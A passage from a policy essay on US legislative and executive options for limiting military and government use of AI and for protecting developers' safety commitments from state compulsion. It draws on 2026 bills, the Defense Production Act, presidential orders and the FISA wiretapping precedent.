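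Both bills cleared committee in June, by 18 to 9 in the Senate and 44 to 12 in the House, MeriTalk reported. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had not advanced beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The two chambers still had to agree on a common text, and later that month the Center for American Progress was still urging them to include strong limits (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

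Several separate bills have moved less:

- Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or to track or target people in the US without an individual legal basis. It would also restrict autonomous lethal force. A summary on congress.wiki (2026) lists no progress since its introduction on 17 March.
- Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons and name accountable individuals for each system. It went to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June.
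- Senator Mark Kelly's *To establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force* (U.S. Senate, 2026) went to the same committee on 4 June. The Senate defence bill includes substantial parts of it.

These bills restrict how the Pentagon uses AI but contain much less on what it may take from a developer. An agency could comply with the rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance and still demand an unreleased model, or a model without its safeguards against biological weapons. The contents list of the Senate defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), includes a section headed "Biosecurity procurement requirements for covered artificial intelligence models", so the committee has at least considered what safeguards the models the Pentagon buys should have.

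Congress could also restrict the data that agencies buy. In testimony to a House subcommittee (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026), Guariglia asked Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying personal data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed the bill by 219 to 199 in 2024, but it never became law. The ban would apply whichever model an agency used, so officials could not avoid it by switching AI suppliers.

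### Approval from Congress before the government uses AI

Legislators can't foresee every dangerous use of AI, so *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a default ban. The proposal appears in an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, and is not a bill.

1. Congress lists high-risk areas, which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military operations inside the country.
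2. Using general AI systems in those areas becomes illegal unless a statute permits it. Testing remains legal.
3. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal for a particular system, including its safeguards, its permitted users and the changes officials may make to it.
4. Congress amends the proposal and votes on it as ordinary legislation.

Under this default, a use stays illegal if Congress does nothing, whereas a normal ban would leave officials free to use anything it doesn't cover. An official who wants to remove a safeguard from an approved system may need a new vote.

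The proposal would also punish vendors that wilfully help with an illegal use. This could be the part that protects developers most, because a chief executive under pressure from a defence secretary could answer that complying would be a crime, and the secretary could not waive the law. In Schelling's terms, the company would have visibly given up the power to concede.

LawAI admits that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical staff, and suggests a new congressional office of AI experts. Gridlock could also block good systems, and officials might respond by describing a risky system as a test. In a war, Congress would probably approve whatever the president asked for, as it often has. Even then, members would have to vote for it publicly or in a classified session, which takes longer than sending a letter from the Commerce Department.

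### Amending the Defense Production Act

According to the Congressional Research Service, the DPA Modernization Act would change when a president may order goods and services and how agencies coordinate their orders. It would not settle whether an order may require a company to alter its product.

A short amendment could settle it, for example:

> No order under Title I may require a person to supply an AI model without a published safeguard against biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, or to hand over the weights of a model that the person has not released, unless Congress has approved that order by law.

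This would put such an order in Jackson's weakest category. Courts could apply the rule easily, since they would need to know only whether the safeguard was published and whether Congress had voted. It would not cover contract terms on surveillance or weapons, which belong in rules about the Pentagon's own conduct.

Officials barred from ordering a developer to hand over its weights might still threaten it with a supply-chain-risk designation or export-licence restrictions. The amendment would therefore need a companion rule barring agencies from penalising a company for refusing what the law forbids them to order. Anthropic won on a similar point in San Francisco on First Amendment grounds, but with a statute the next developer would not have to prove that officials were punishing its speech.

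### Orders and accords that a president can withdraw

Federal policy on advanced AI comes mostly from presidential documents. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes a mix of executive orders, a national security memorandum and export directives, with no overarching set of federal regulations. Under the order of 2 June, the benchmarks used to decide which new models qualify for the voluntary review may stay classified.

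Such rules can disappear quickly. The memorandum of 5 June, known as NSPM-11, replaced a Biden-era directive centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's contract refers to that directive, so the company may have to rely on its claim that the contract keeps the older version in force.

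The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Outside auditors might notice a missing safeguard, which could help against state compulsion if they reported publicly. But the accord puts duties on the companies, and a president who found an auditor inconvenient could drop the arrangement without asking Congress.

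Officials can write presidential documents in weeks and correct them as models change, and agencies usually obey them. But the president can withdraw them, and is also the person most likely to want a safety commitment overridden.

### Amodei's proposal and the power to block

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for the leading AI developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies favour rules their smaller rivals cannot afford.

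A developer that voluntarily slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, as Anthropic argued when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. A law like this would help because it would slow the competitors too. It would also bring evaluators into the company who might notice a safeguard being removed.

But a government that can block training can also use that power as a threat. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill from July that raises the same difficulty. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. An administration that wanted a model without safeguards could suggest that the developer's next training run looked risky, without ever linking the two in writing.

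Quick access to a judge would weaken such a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer values its commitment at 40 and loses 2 for each day that officials block its training. If a court takes 90 days to rule, the developer loses 180 by resisting, so it gives in. If the law requires a ruling within 14 days, it loses at most 28, so it can wait for the ruling. With these numbers, the deadline has to be shorter than 20 days for resisting to be worthwhile.

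The agency that can block training should also not be the one that buys models for the military. It should publish its reasons for blocking a training run, or give them to a court if they are classified. Congress could bar the agency from making approval conditional on developers giving the government anything that safety testing does not require. Without such terms, a law meant to restrain developers would increase the penalty P that the state can threaten, making every other commitment easier to break.

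### How a statutory floor gives way

Congress can repeal whatever it enacts, and the annual defence bill, which members feel they must pass, gives it an easy opportunity. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons should expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to update them. This is sensible for technical standards, but an expiry date on a safety floor would let officials who dislike the floor remove the developer's protection by delaying renewal. The Defense Production Act's expiry date instead limits the government, which loses a power when the Act lapses. European legislators face similar pressure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems before most of them had taken effect.

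Emergency waivers are a quicker way around these limits. The Pentagon's directive already lets the deputy defence secretary waive its review of an autonomous weapon for an "urgent military need". The Senate bill does not mention that process, so it is unclear whether it would survive if the bill passed. Slotkin's bill would require the defence secretary to personally sign any waiver of its limit on lethal force. Last year's defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reasons. The notice makes waivers more visible, but the weapon may already be in use by the time Congress receives it.

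Officials can also keep a law and change its meaning in secret. From 2006 the surveillance court accepted the government's reading of Section 215, under which the records of nearly every American phone call could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations. The public learned of this in 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the statute had never authorised the programme. Guariglia, who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, cites decades of such secret interpretations as a reason for Congress to write sharp limits on AI surveillance. In the Senate bill, words like "appropriate" and "monitor" would give government lawyers much more room for interpretation than a rule such as "No AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon."

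A law's definitions can also openly exempt systems from its rules. Last year's defence act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but its definition of a major system excludes those with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research. A very powerful model used by a dozen cleared officers would therefore be exempt.

Enforcement may fail even when a law's meaning is clear. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had watched them. People whose records an AI system had searched would have the same difficulty proving it. Federal prosecution may also fail because the Justice Department answers to the president.

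The closest precedent for a legal minimum that binds both the government and its suppliers comes from the phone companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 made it a crime to wiretap for intelligence purposes outside the procedures Congress set, and let people sue over illegal surveillance. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders the act required. Major phone companies helped the agency. Qwest, a smaller one, reportedly refused to hand over customers' call records because the agency had no court order. The *New York Times* revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, and customers sued AT&T and others.

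In 2008, Congress gave the companies immunity for what they had already done, and the courts dismissed the lawsuits. A future Congress could do the same for AI developers, because no legislature can bind its successors. But the immunity followed years of litigation and public argument, and no company could have been sure of it in 2001. Qwest had a good legal reason to refuse, and a developer's lawyers would likewise have to advise on the statute as it stood.
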